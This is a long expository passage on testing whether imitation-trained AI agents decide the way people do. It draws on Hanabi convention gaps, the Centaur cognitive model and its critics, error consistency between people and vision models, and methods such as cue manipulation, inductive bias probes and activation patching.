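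People also use different methods for the same problem, and averages can hide this. In *The perils of averaging data over strategies* (1987), Robert Siegler studied young children doing simple addition. Their average times suggested that they started from the larger number and counted up by the smaller one. But when Siegler asked how they had solved each problem, they described five methods and reported counting up from the larger number only about a third of the time. A model fitted to the averages would have been wrong about how the children got most of their answers.

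Imitation training pools data from different people in the same way. If half the players in the data calculate and the other half rely on patterns, the network that best predicts them all may decide differently from both groups. Giving the network each player's rating helps only a little, because players of equal strength can still use different methods.

People can be wrong about how they decide. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. But K. Anders Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal reports as data* (1980) that people can often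 say accurately what they are thinking about during a task, even if they are poor at explaining later what caused their choice. The time Siegler's children took on each problem supported their reports, because it fitted the method they said they had used.

A chess player's explanation of a move is therefore weak evidence about what an imitation agent would have to reproduce. Thinking times, eye movements and responses to altered positions are better evidence, but they support only fairly coarse descriptions, such as "considers a few moves and checks the most dangerous replies". Buller's definition of strong equivalence, which pairs off every intermediate state, requires far more detail than anyone has about people. Researchers can test whether an agent's method falls within the range of methods that people use, but only in as much detail as they can distinguish those methods. Maia-2's beginner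 play may fail even this weaker test if beginners usually blunder because they haven't seen the threat.

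## Whether the resemblance holds in new and rare situations

Researchers have closely examined the internals of a few chess networks, but for most agents they have only behavioral evidence. That evidence is most useful when it comes from situations the training data barely covers, because two processes that agree in common situations can disagree in rare or new ones.

Training does little to correct an agent's mistakes in rare situations, because they barely affect its average penalty. Suppose one situation makes up 1% of the recorded moments, and people nearly always respond to it the same way. An agent that gets it wrong half the time adds less than 0.01 to its average penalty.

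An agent that fails in a rare situation may still use the same decision process as people. It may have seen too few examples to learn the human response, and people also do badly in unfamiliar situations. To interpret the failure, we need to know what people do in the same situation and whether the agent had enough examples to learn from.

### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outward, so they can see everyone's cards but their own. The team tries to build a stack in each of five colors, from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain color or rank. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit on a stack, and the third mistake ends the game.

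Tokens are scarce, so players read extra meaning into hints. If I point out that your newest card is red, you still don't know its rank, but many players would take this as a request to play the card at once. This kind of shared understanding is called a convention.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how far players rely on conventions. They used the convention gap, which compares how often plays should fail, if hints carry only their literal content, with how often they do fail:

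$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \;-\; \frac{\text{number of plays that failed}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of plays, and $p_i$ is the exact probability that play $i$ fails, given the hints the player has received and the cards they can see. Suppose five plays have failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%. We would expect two failures, so if only one play fails, the gap is 20 percentage points. A partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a positive gap, so a positive gap doesn't prove that there is a convention.

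The researchers compared people with a series of agents that had learned Hanabi without human games. The level-1 agent learned to take past actions at face value, and each later level could infer more from them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and it was 26.2 for people. These people play on a website whose community publishes and teaches its conventions. A larger gap doesn't mean better play, since level 5 averaged 24.2 points out of a possible 25 and the people averaged 18.5.

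Level 5 most often plays a card right after a color hint about it, and in that situation the gap is almost the same for people (40.9) and level 5 (40.3). People and level 5 differ when a hint about one card leads the partner to play another. The community teaches a move called the finesse, in which the partner responds to such a hint by playing a card from an agreed position in the hand. In 193 human plays fitting this description, the literal failure probability averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Level 5 rarely makes such plays.

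### Cloning the players

Researchers often use clones of human players in place of people when they test how well an agent cooperates with humans. To see what a clone preserves, Fukushima and Puphal trained one on about 1,700 human games from a second collection. As a control, they trained a network of the same design on the same number of games played by level 5. Before training, they registered a prediction that the human clone would keep the common conventions and lose the ones that set people apart from the agents.

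When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the control clone scored zero in 97% of games. Each clone therefore played 500 games with the level-5 agent instead, and only the clone's plays were counted. The table gives the convention gap in percentage points.

| Card played | People | Level 5 | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a color hint about it | 51 to 52 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
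| Any card, right after a color hint about another card | 61.3 | 13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, right after a rank hint about another card | 41.1 | 10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 48.8 | 23.5 | −32.0 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | 43.2 | 18.3 | −17.6 |

The clone handled the common convention at least as well as the people it copied. In the rest of the table, its gap was near zero or strongly negative, and 95.5% of its plays of the newest unhinted card failed. It had learned that people sometimes play cards without a hint, but it had not learned when this is safe.

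The control did much better overall. Its gaps across situations correlated with level 5's at 0.929, so 1,700 games were enough to preserve most of level 5's pattern. In a separate series of clones, the correlation rose from 0.842 with 1,858 games to 0.967 with 20,000. The largest clone also had nearly the same overall gap as level 5, at 21.2 points.

### A different process or thin data?

A shortage of data could explain much of the human clone's failure. The second collection contains only 736 plays of unhinted cards in 1,752 games, and 229 of those plays followed a hint about another card. Fukushima and Puphal note that what the clone lost depended on how often a situation came up in training, not on how large the human gap was. The control, a clone of level 5, had the same problem with newest unhinted cards. Its gap there was 2.6 points, compared with 23.5 for level 5 itself, even though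 it had no human way of thinking to reproduce.

A new member of the community can learn the finesse by reading a description of it, while the clone has to work it out from a couple of hundred examples scattered through the games. They might still use it in the same way once they have learned it.

The choice of partner is another problem. The human figures come from people playing with others who share their conventions, but the clone played with level 5, which seldom uses indirect hints. If the clone had learned the finesse perfectly, it would treat level 5's hints about other cards as requests to play, and would lose lives because they weren't requests. Another experiment by Fukushima and Puphal shows how much the partner can matter. When level 5 played with level 1 instead of a copy of itself, with its own policy unchanged, its failure rate after a color hint rose from about 1% to 13.3%,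 and its gap in that situation fell from about 40 points to 14.

Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner alone can't explain the clone's result on newest unhinted cards, because the control had the same partner, level 5, and did better. But the control had never seen a finesse, so it had no finesse habit that could fail with level 5. The clone may not know the convention, or it may know it but have a partner that doesn't. To tell which, we would need to know how people do with level 5, or how the clone does with people.

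The experiment is strong evidence that a clone can match people in common situations and play nothing like them in rare ones, but weak evidence that it decides by a different process. Fukushima and Puphal say that the gap describes the product of a player's decisions, not the process behind them. They also leave open whether the conventions would survive with far more training data. They didn't test the human stand-ins that other researchers use, which were trained on 147,621 games and then trained further.

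### Centaur and its new situations

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. It describes Centaur, which was built by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The loss was computed only on the participants' responses, so this was behavior cloning with text instead of a screen.

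The researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment from training, and also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. The table gives the average penalty per response, where lower is better. A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the participant's actual choice, and 0.58 corresponds to 56%. The cognitive models are small sets of equations that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task.

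| | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option added to a task with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in the two-step task, which psychologists designed to reveal how people learn. In the usual version, a participant chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time, and an alien there may hand over treasure. Suppose an unusual flight ends in treasure. Someone who repeats whatever led to treasure will choose the same ship again, while someone who keeps track of where the ships usually go will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. People use a mix of both strategies.

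These situations vary in how new they are. The carpet version changes a task's wording but not its structure. The training data contained no tasks of this kind with exactly three options, but it did contain some with more. Logical reasoning was the furthest from the training data, and even Centaur gave people's answers a typical probability of only about 19%. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur predicted people well in six more kinds of experiment outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

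Besides predicting people's choices one at a time, Centaur played the two-step task by itself, with its own choices fed back into the transcript. Its runs showed the same range of learning styles as people's. In another experiment, participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial agent. Like the human participants, Centaur did much better with people (64% against 35%). A model that could fit any regular sequence equally well shouldn't show that difference.

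### Taking away the task

Centaur's critics have mostly tested what it relies on by removing parts of its input. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of trials. In another, they deleted everything except the sequence of buttons the participant had pressed. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

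Centaur kept predicting the participants' original choices even when the necessary information was gone or it was told to answer J. Liu and Ding had expected a model that understood the tasks to fall to chance in the first case and answer J in the second. With the instructions missing or misleading, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, and with only the button presses it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't really understand instructions. They add that it did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, and that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

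The three changes don't provide equally strong evidence against Centaur. Deleting the instructions still leaves much of the information about the task. In one of the experiments, the remaining text describes a tree's leaves and branches, the button the participant pressed, the points earned, and the points the other button would have earned. A careful reader could work out most of the rules from a few such trials.

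The order to output J confuses following an instruction with predicting a participant. Centaur was trained to predict a participant, and the transcript after the order shows one who keeps pressing both buttons. A person asked to predict that participant would soon stop taking the order seriously. Liu and Ding also scored Centaur against people who had never received the order. Only the first few choices, before the transcript contradicts the order, could show whether Centaur responds to it, and we would need to know how people respond to the same text.

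The result with only button presses is more damaging to the claim that Centaur's score reflects how people think about a task. Given the sequence of presses and nothing about the task, Centaur still twice beat cognitive models that had access to the whole task. People tend to repeat themselves or alternate, and Centaur can exploit this, much as a clone with the copycat problem exploits a player's previous action. But if button presses alone are enough to beat a cognitive model, that model is also a weak standard of comparison.

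Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when its input didn't include the task, and it did worse than them on some other tasks when the past choices were missing.

Some later evidence points the other way. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen models of the same kind, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. The study removed the instructions, stimuli, feedback or past choices in 32 experiments. The models relied on different information in different tasks, a pattern the paper calls "difficult to reconcile with pure shortcut learning". Larger models had no real advantage on familiar experiments but did better on unfamiliar ones.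 These results make a single all-purpose shortcut unlikely, but the models could still be using many smaller ones, each suited to a kind of task. The paper draws only modest conclusions about what this sort of training produces.

### Predicting a participant and being one

A model that predicts each choice well may still behave strangely when it has to make the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a task in which one of two options is rewarded more often, until the two switch without warning. A model that usually repeats the previous choice can predict most of a participant's choices, like the driving policy that repeats the driver's last action. But when the model plays by itself, it will pick the better option only about half the time, because it ignores the rewards.

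Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task and found that it adapted only weakly when the rewards reversed, and in some runs it never switched. Llama, which predicted the choices less well, adapted more convincingly. The comparison was with a simulated learner, not with people, so it is stronger evidence that Centaur failed to respond to rewards than that it departed from human behavior.

Their other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have several choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur was trained on this task, but its choices didn't show the effect. It wasn't trained on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and then notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people did.

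Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself, and they reported a close match with people. Centaur earned about 54 points on average, compared with 53 for the participants, and seemed to explore about as much. Namazova and colleagues instead tracked how choices changed as the remaining trials ran out, which can differ even between players who earn the same total. Their measure is better evidence of how players decide, because the experiment varies the number of remaining choices to test whether people take it into account.

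*Centaur* has also done well in at least one demanding use, generating data for psychological theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories from experiments on participants that Centaur simulated. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments and report that such theories can generalize to people. So the simulated choices must carry some information about human choices, at least in experiments where participants choose between pairs of options.

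### Human limits and the LAPITHS score

A model can also differ from people by performing too well. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and therefore behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A difference in memory is unsurprising, since Centaur can access the whole transcript at every choice. It matters because memory limits affect how people decide. In the two-step task, people rely less on where the ships usually go when they have to remember something else at the same time.

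Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to put a number on the difference between performance and process. LAPITHS is a framework for judging claims that a language model is human-like. It includes a score for how well a system's structure fits psychological theory, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how well its performance matches people's. For the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.17 on structure, 0.37 on generality and 0.96 on performance. Structure counts for half of the total:

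$$0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.25 \times 0.37 + 0.25 \times 0.96 \approx 0.42$$

Centaur's low structure score reflects judgments about its design more than findings about its internal workings. Da Pelo and colleagues gave it no credit for learning from feedback, because its parameters stay fixed during the task. But its internal activity changes as the transcript grows, and could keep a running estimate of what each alien is worth. They also gave it no credit for planning with the ships' usual routes, because it has no explicit mechanism for this. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied had no search program either, but it still looked ahead. If someone found both abilities inside Centaur, its total would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. When Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights in their formula by 30%, the total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51, but that check doesn't cover errors in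 the judgments.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to reproduce Centaur's performance with ordinary language models that had no training on the psychology data. Five such models, each given a file of information about the two-step task, reached average penalties of 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. But the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial, which no participant could know. When the researchers withheld those outcomes, the penalty rose to 0.669 for one model and 0.688 for another, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. The experiment illustrates how information unavailable to participants can produce a human-looking score, but it gives little reason to think that an ordinary model can match Centaur using only the information a participant has.

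Da Pelo and colleagues make a stronger objection to the evidence from response times. Binz and colleagues had found that people took longer over choices about which Centaur was less certain, and treated this as evidence for the model beyond its match to people's choices. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty comes directly from the choice probabilities that Centaur learned to match. Unlike people, Centaur doesn't take longer over a hard choice. Binz and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of people's brain activity. This result is harder to dismiss because the training used no brain data. But as with other brain comparisons, better prediction doesn't establish that the model and the brain take the same steps.

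### What the Centaur team has claimed

Some of the dispute is about a claim that Binz and colleagues have since softened. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary by researchers who build cognitive models, points out that an early version of the Centaur paper presented the model as the first true unified model of human cognition. The commentary describes Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. In the published version, Binz and colleagues say the next task is to turn Centaur into a unified theory, and they suggest examining its internal representations to form hypotheses about people.

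The paper also contains some evidence against the charge that Centaur relies on shortcuts. A model that had only memorized patterns from its training experiments should do badly with new participants, stories and tasks, and Centaur did well with them. Liu and Ding didn't examine those results. The results don't rule out shortcuts, though, because a habit such as repeating the last choice would carry over to a new story as easily as an understanding of the task would. Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication.

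### Comparing the two cases

The Hanabi clone and Centaur both did well in situations where they had plenty of training data. The tests outside those situations differ in what they changed and in how clearly we can predict what a human-like process would do.

| What changed | What a human-like process predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi clone: rare situations, with level 5 as partner | A large gap if the partner shares the convention, unclear otherwise | A gap near or below zero |
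| Centaur: new story or a third option | Choices that change as people's do | Better predictions than Llama or the cognitive models |
| Centaur: instructions missing | Slightly worse predictions, since the trials reveal much of the task | Worse, but still better than the cognitive models |
| Centaur: order to output J | J at first, unclear once the record contradicts the order | Continued to predict the original choices |
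| Centaur: only button presses left | Predictions based on habit alone | Beat the cognitive models on two of four tasks |
| Centaur: playing the horizon task by itself | More exploration when more choices remain | No such effect in Namazova and colleagues' test |
| Centaur: playing the card-sorting test by itself | Few errors after the hidden rule changes | Many more errors than people |

The new stories, the third option, the horizon task and the card-sorting test allow a direct comparison because people faced the same conditions as Centaur. Centaur did well on the first two, where its input included what a real participant had just done, and badly on the other two, where it had only its own choices to go on. This suggests that it has learned a good deal about following a participant's behavior, but less about responding to the task as a participant would. Covariate shift may explain part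 of the difference, since Centaur's own odd choices become part of its input. But a person who makes an odd choice in the card-sorting test can still use the feedback to get back to the right rule, and Centaur often didn't.

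## Tests that can separate the two cases

Several tests of Centaur are hard to interpret because nobody put people through the same conditions, so we can only guess how people would have responded. A better test compares the hypothesis that an agent decides as people do with a specific alternative. The tester finds a situation where the two hypotheses predict different actions, writes down the predictions, and then puts both people and the agent in that situation.

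### How many rounds the corridor needs

Muting the sound in the corridor separates the person from the bot that reads coordinates. Without sound, the person turns in 50% of the rounds with an enemy near, while the bot still turns in 70%. To learn the human rate, we have to mute the sound for people too.

The number of muted rounds required from each side is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.21)}{0.04} \approx 90$$

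where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two turning rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Smaller differences cost much more. It takes about 380 rounds each to tell 50% from 60%, and about 1,560 to tell 50% from 55%.

More logs of ordinary play wouldn't help, because the bot would turn at the same rate in ordinary rounds whether it reads coordinates or behaves like a person. By Bayes' rule, those rounds leave the odds between the two accounts unchanged, however many are logged. In a muted round, the probability of a turn is 0.7 if the bot reads coordinates and 0.5 if it behaves like a person. Each turn therefore multiplies the odds in favor of coordinates by 1.4, and each failure to turn multiplies them by 0.6. If the bot turns in 63 of 90 muted rounds, the combined ratio is $1.4^{63} \times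 0.6^{27}$, or about 1,600 to 1 in favor of coordinates. Jarrett and colleagues note that the only attempt to come close to inferring how an agent plans from behavior alone needed behavior from several environments and some built-in assumptions.

Ninety rounds is a minimum, because rounds played by the same person resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, 90 rounds from nine people give about as much information as 47 independent ones. The bot has a similar problem, since all its rounds come from one training run, and another run might have produced a bot that responds to sound. People also start looking over their shoulders after a few muted rounds, so the tester should scatter these among ordinary ones.

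Writing down the predictions matters most when the tester tries many changes. Someone who tests 20 cues on a bot that matches people on all of them still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Showing that a bot matches people is harder than showing that it differs from them. If people and a bot each turn in 45 of 90 muted rounds, their true rates could still differ by about 15 percentage points. Showing that the rates are within 10 points of each other would take about 430 rounds each. A small experiment that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that an agent is human-like.

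Sometimes a tester can't change a cue in the middle of a round but can choose how the round begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to work out which features an expert responds to. Its method keeps a feature only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. For example, a game server might happen to start enemies closer on nights when it shows falling snow, which would make snow seem to matter to players. If the tester sets the starting distance at random, the link between snow and distance disappears, and the method can discard the snow.

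Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature the expert uses. One assumption is that irrelevant features don't influence the expert, which may not be true of people. They tested the method only on two simple simulations, a cart balancing a pole and an arm reaching for a target.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

A turning rate is a total, and two players with the same total can go wrong in different rounds. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing people and machines by error consistency, which measures how far they go wrong on the same items. They calculate it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

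$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items that both deciders get right or both get wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Two deciders who are each right 80% of the time would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of items by chance. The table shows what different levels of agreement mean for 100 items.

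| | Agreement 68% | Agreement 70% | Agreement 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 65 | 75 |
| Only one right | 32 | 30 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Even at 70% agreement, the two deciders share only one more error than chance would produce. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a more intuitive interpretation of kappa. For two equally accurate deciders, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement.

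This reading fails when the accuracies differ. If a machine is right 95% of the time and a person is right 75% of the time, they agree on only 80% of items even when the person makes every error the machine makes, and kappa is 0.27. If the machine makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the person does. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 1,000 items on which accuracy is around 75%. With 400 items, kappa is still uncertain over a range of about 0.2.

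A high kappa, like any match in output, doesn't prove that two deciders work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. But deciders that share a strategy can make inconsistent errors if the strategy is random. For example, two copies of a guard who turns at random for 70% of approaching enemies would have a kappa of about zero. A low kappa therefore counts against a shared process only if people's own errors depend on the item, which we can check by comparing people with one another.

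Agreement between people also limits how high a machine can be expected to score. A perfect copy of one participant would agree with the others only as much as that participant does. If two people typically have a kappa of 0.33, a machine that scores 0.30 with them is doing very well, though 0.30 looks low on a scale that goes up to 1.

A clone trained on pooled play could exceed this human ceiling if it always takes its most probable action. If 70% of people miss a certain enemy, two people chosen at random agree about it 58% of the time, while a clone that always misses it agrees with 70% of people. Such a clone would resemble the average of many people more than it resembled any one of them.

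### Errors of people and vision models

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. They used kappa, which measures how much two observers' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was about the same, 0.066, between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so the brain-inspired design had hardly changed which pictures the network got wrong.

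For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, but people agreed with one another about which images were hard much more than any model agreed with people. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, came closest to people overall.

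In the same study, two networks of different design trained on the same photographs had a kappa of 0.56 on heavily stylized images, while two networks of the same design trained on different pictures had a kappa of only 0.09. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. So two clones trained on the same recordings could agree closely about when to turn without either using the cue that people use.

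Klein and colleagues later added margins of error to the 2021 results. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but most differences between models were too small to trust. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their likeness to the brain, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second in error consistency.

*LAION-C* (2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six new kinds of distortion, such as images rebuilt as mosaics or covered in stickers. The best models matched or beat the best people, but kappa between models and people still ranged from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older models. The paper concludes that models have become better without becoming more human-like. That may be right, but when a model is much more accurate than people, that difference alone limits how high kappa can be.

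Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, addressed part of this problem by grouping distortions according to how much they reduced human accuracy. They excluded images so distorted that people were guessing, because people's errors no longer agree on such images. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. Among models trained only on images, convolutional networks were closer to people on mildly distorted images, and vision transformers were closer on badly distorted ones. No model came near the level of agreement among people. The image-and-text models tested, CLIP and BLIP, are several years old, so the result may not hold for today's systems.

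To use error consistency on a game agent, a tester has to give the agent and human players identical situations. In live play, the first different choice leads to a different game, so the tester could cut 1,000 short clips that each end just before a decision, and ask people and the agent what to do next. The clips should come from conditions missing from the training data, because training already rewards an imitation agent for reproducing people's errors in familiar conditions.

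### Teaching the agent a new task

We can also learn what an agent has picked up from one task by watching how it learns another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed such a test, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. Someone who knows physics and someone who has memorized the paths of the planets may predict equally well where the planets will be tomorrow, but they will make different guesses about a new problem.

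The tester first proposes a set of states that the model might be using to organize its inputs, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. Next come many small, artificial tasks, each of which gives every state a label at random. The tester retrains a copy of the model on a few examples from each task and sees how it labels the rest. In the simplest version, there are two scores:

$$\text{respects state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

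$$\text{distinguishes state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the model after retraining on the examples $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state that input $x$ belongs to. A model that organizes its inputs by these states should give the same label to inputs in the same state and usually different labels to inputs in different states. Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every input the same label would get a perfect score on the first.

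In their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. But when they tested how it generalized from new tasks, it often treated orbits in similar physical states differently and orbits in different states alike.

They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The network's predictions fit a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true physical state recovered Newton's law every time.

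Tests with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on game records nearly always chose legal moves, but didn't reliably use the board when learning new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues retrained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong while getting the set of legal moves right. It had kept about as much of the board as its original task required. Training likewise pushes a cloned player to keep only as much of the situation as it needs to predict the next key press.

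These results show that a model can predict extremely well without the structure we would expect behind its predictions. People might fail the same tests, since most people who can catch a ball couldn't write down a law of motion. A test of human likeness would have to take its states from people, preferably by teaching them the same new task.

In the corridor, we could show people and the bot a few dozen ordinary rounds, labeled "A" if an enemy is near and "B" otherwise. Either the sound of footsteps or the enemy's distance would explain these labels equally well. We could then play a round in which an enemy approaches silently while a camera shows people where it is. People who had learned that "A" means footsteps would answer "B", while a bot that had learned that "A" means a nearby enemy would answer "A". If people disagreed with each other, we would learn that sound isn't the only way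 people group the rounds.

A failure may also come from how the input is represented. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the planetary failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had presented the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the task, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

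Their network learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. Its internal activity closely encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, when it was given the last 100 positions, and the force, as in Newton's, when it was given only the last two. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, even though the other represented the forces behind the motion better. The designers' choice of memory, rather than the data, determined which method the network learned. Giving a game agent a more human memory might similarly change how it decides as well as how well it plays.

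### Changing the agent's internal states

Liu and colleagues found the ellipses and forces with probes, like those used on the chess networks. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several quantities can be read from the same activity, a probe can't identify which the network relies on.

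In the corridor, a probe trained on ordinary rounds might detect footsteps from the bot's activity with 99% accuracy while responding to the enemy's distance, because footsteps and a nearby enemy always occur together in those rounds. The logs have the same weakness. The tester should at least check the probe on rounds where an enemy is near but silent.

Changing the activity gives more direct evidence. The tester records the bot's internal activity in a round with footsteps, then runs a quiet round and replaces part of its activity with the recorded values. Suppose this raises the bot's turning rate from 10% to 58%, when real footsteps would have raised it to 70%. The replaced part then carries

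$$\frac{0.58 - 0.10}{0.70 - 0.10} = 80\%$$

of the effect. If the rate stays at 10%, the information may be present without affecting the choice, at least by that route. This is how Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the chess network Leela.

Copying activity from one round into another can create a combination of activity that never occurs in play, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its normal behavior. A network can also have two routes to the same choice, so disabling only one changes nothing. Testers can guard against these problems by copying only from realistic situations and by disabling suspected routes together as well as separately.

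More basically, we can rarely do the same experiment on people. In a network, a tester can record every value, change one and replay the same moment as many times as needed. No one can return a human player to exactly the same state to try again. Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disturb a person's brain, but they affect a whole patch of tissue. Electrodes placed for medical reasons are more precise, but few people have them, and only where their treatment requires.

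Some cruder interventions can be used on both people and agents. Testers can leave a player with less memory for the game by having them remember a string of digits while guarding the corridor, and they can shorten an agent's memory too. If people start missing enemies they saw ten seconds ago, an agent that remembers as they do should start missing the same ones. This test still compares behavior, but under a change aimed at one part of the decision process. Studying the agent's internals can suggest which part to target.

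### Choosing among the tests

The tests differ in what they can exclude and in whether they require new data from people.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action statistics in ordinary play | That the agent behaves like people even in familiar conditions | Information, cues and computation | Little, if logs exist |
| Swapping video frames while keeping past actions | That the agent responds to the picture, if nothing changes | Which part of the picture matters | Computing time, no people |
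| Changing one cue for people and agent | That both depend on that cue to the same degree | Other cues, and the steps from cue to action | About 90 rounds each for a 20-point difference, 430 to show a match within 10 points |
| Error consistency | That the agent finds the same items hard as people do | Whether shared errors have the same cause | At least 1,000 items, shown to several people |
| Rare and new situations | That likeness in common situations extends to others | Whether a failure comes from a different process or too little data | Recordings of people in those situations |
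| Teaching a new task | That the agent organizes situations in the proposed way | Whether retraining caused the failure, and what people would do | Many retraining runs, plus lessons for people |
| Changing internal activity | A proposed account of the agent's own steps | Whether people take those steps | Access to the network and skilled work |

For a game agent trained on video, it makes sense to start, before running any experiments, by listing the inputs that the agent and a human player each receive. An agent with no sound input can't react to muting, so an unchanged turning rate would only confirm what is already on the list. People in the comparison should play with the same input limits as the agent.

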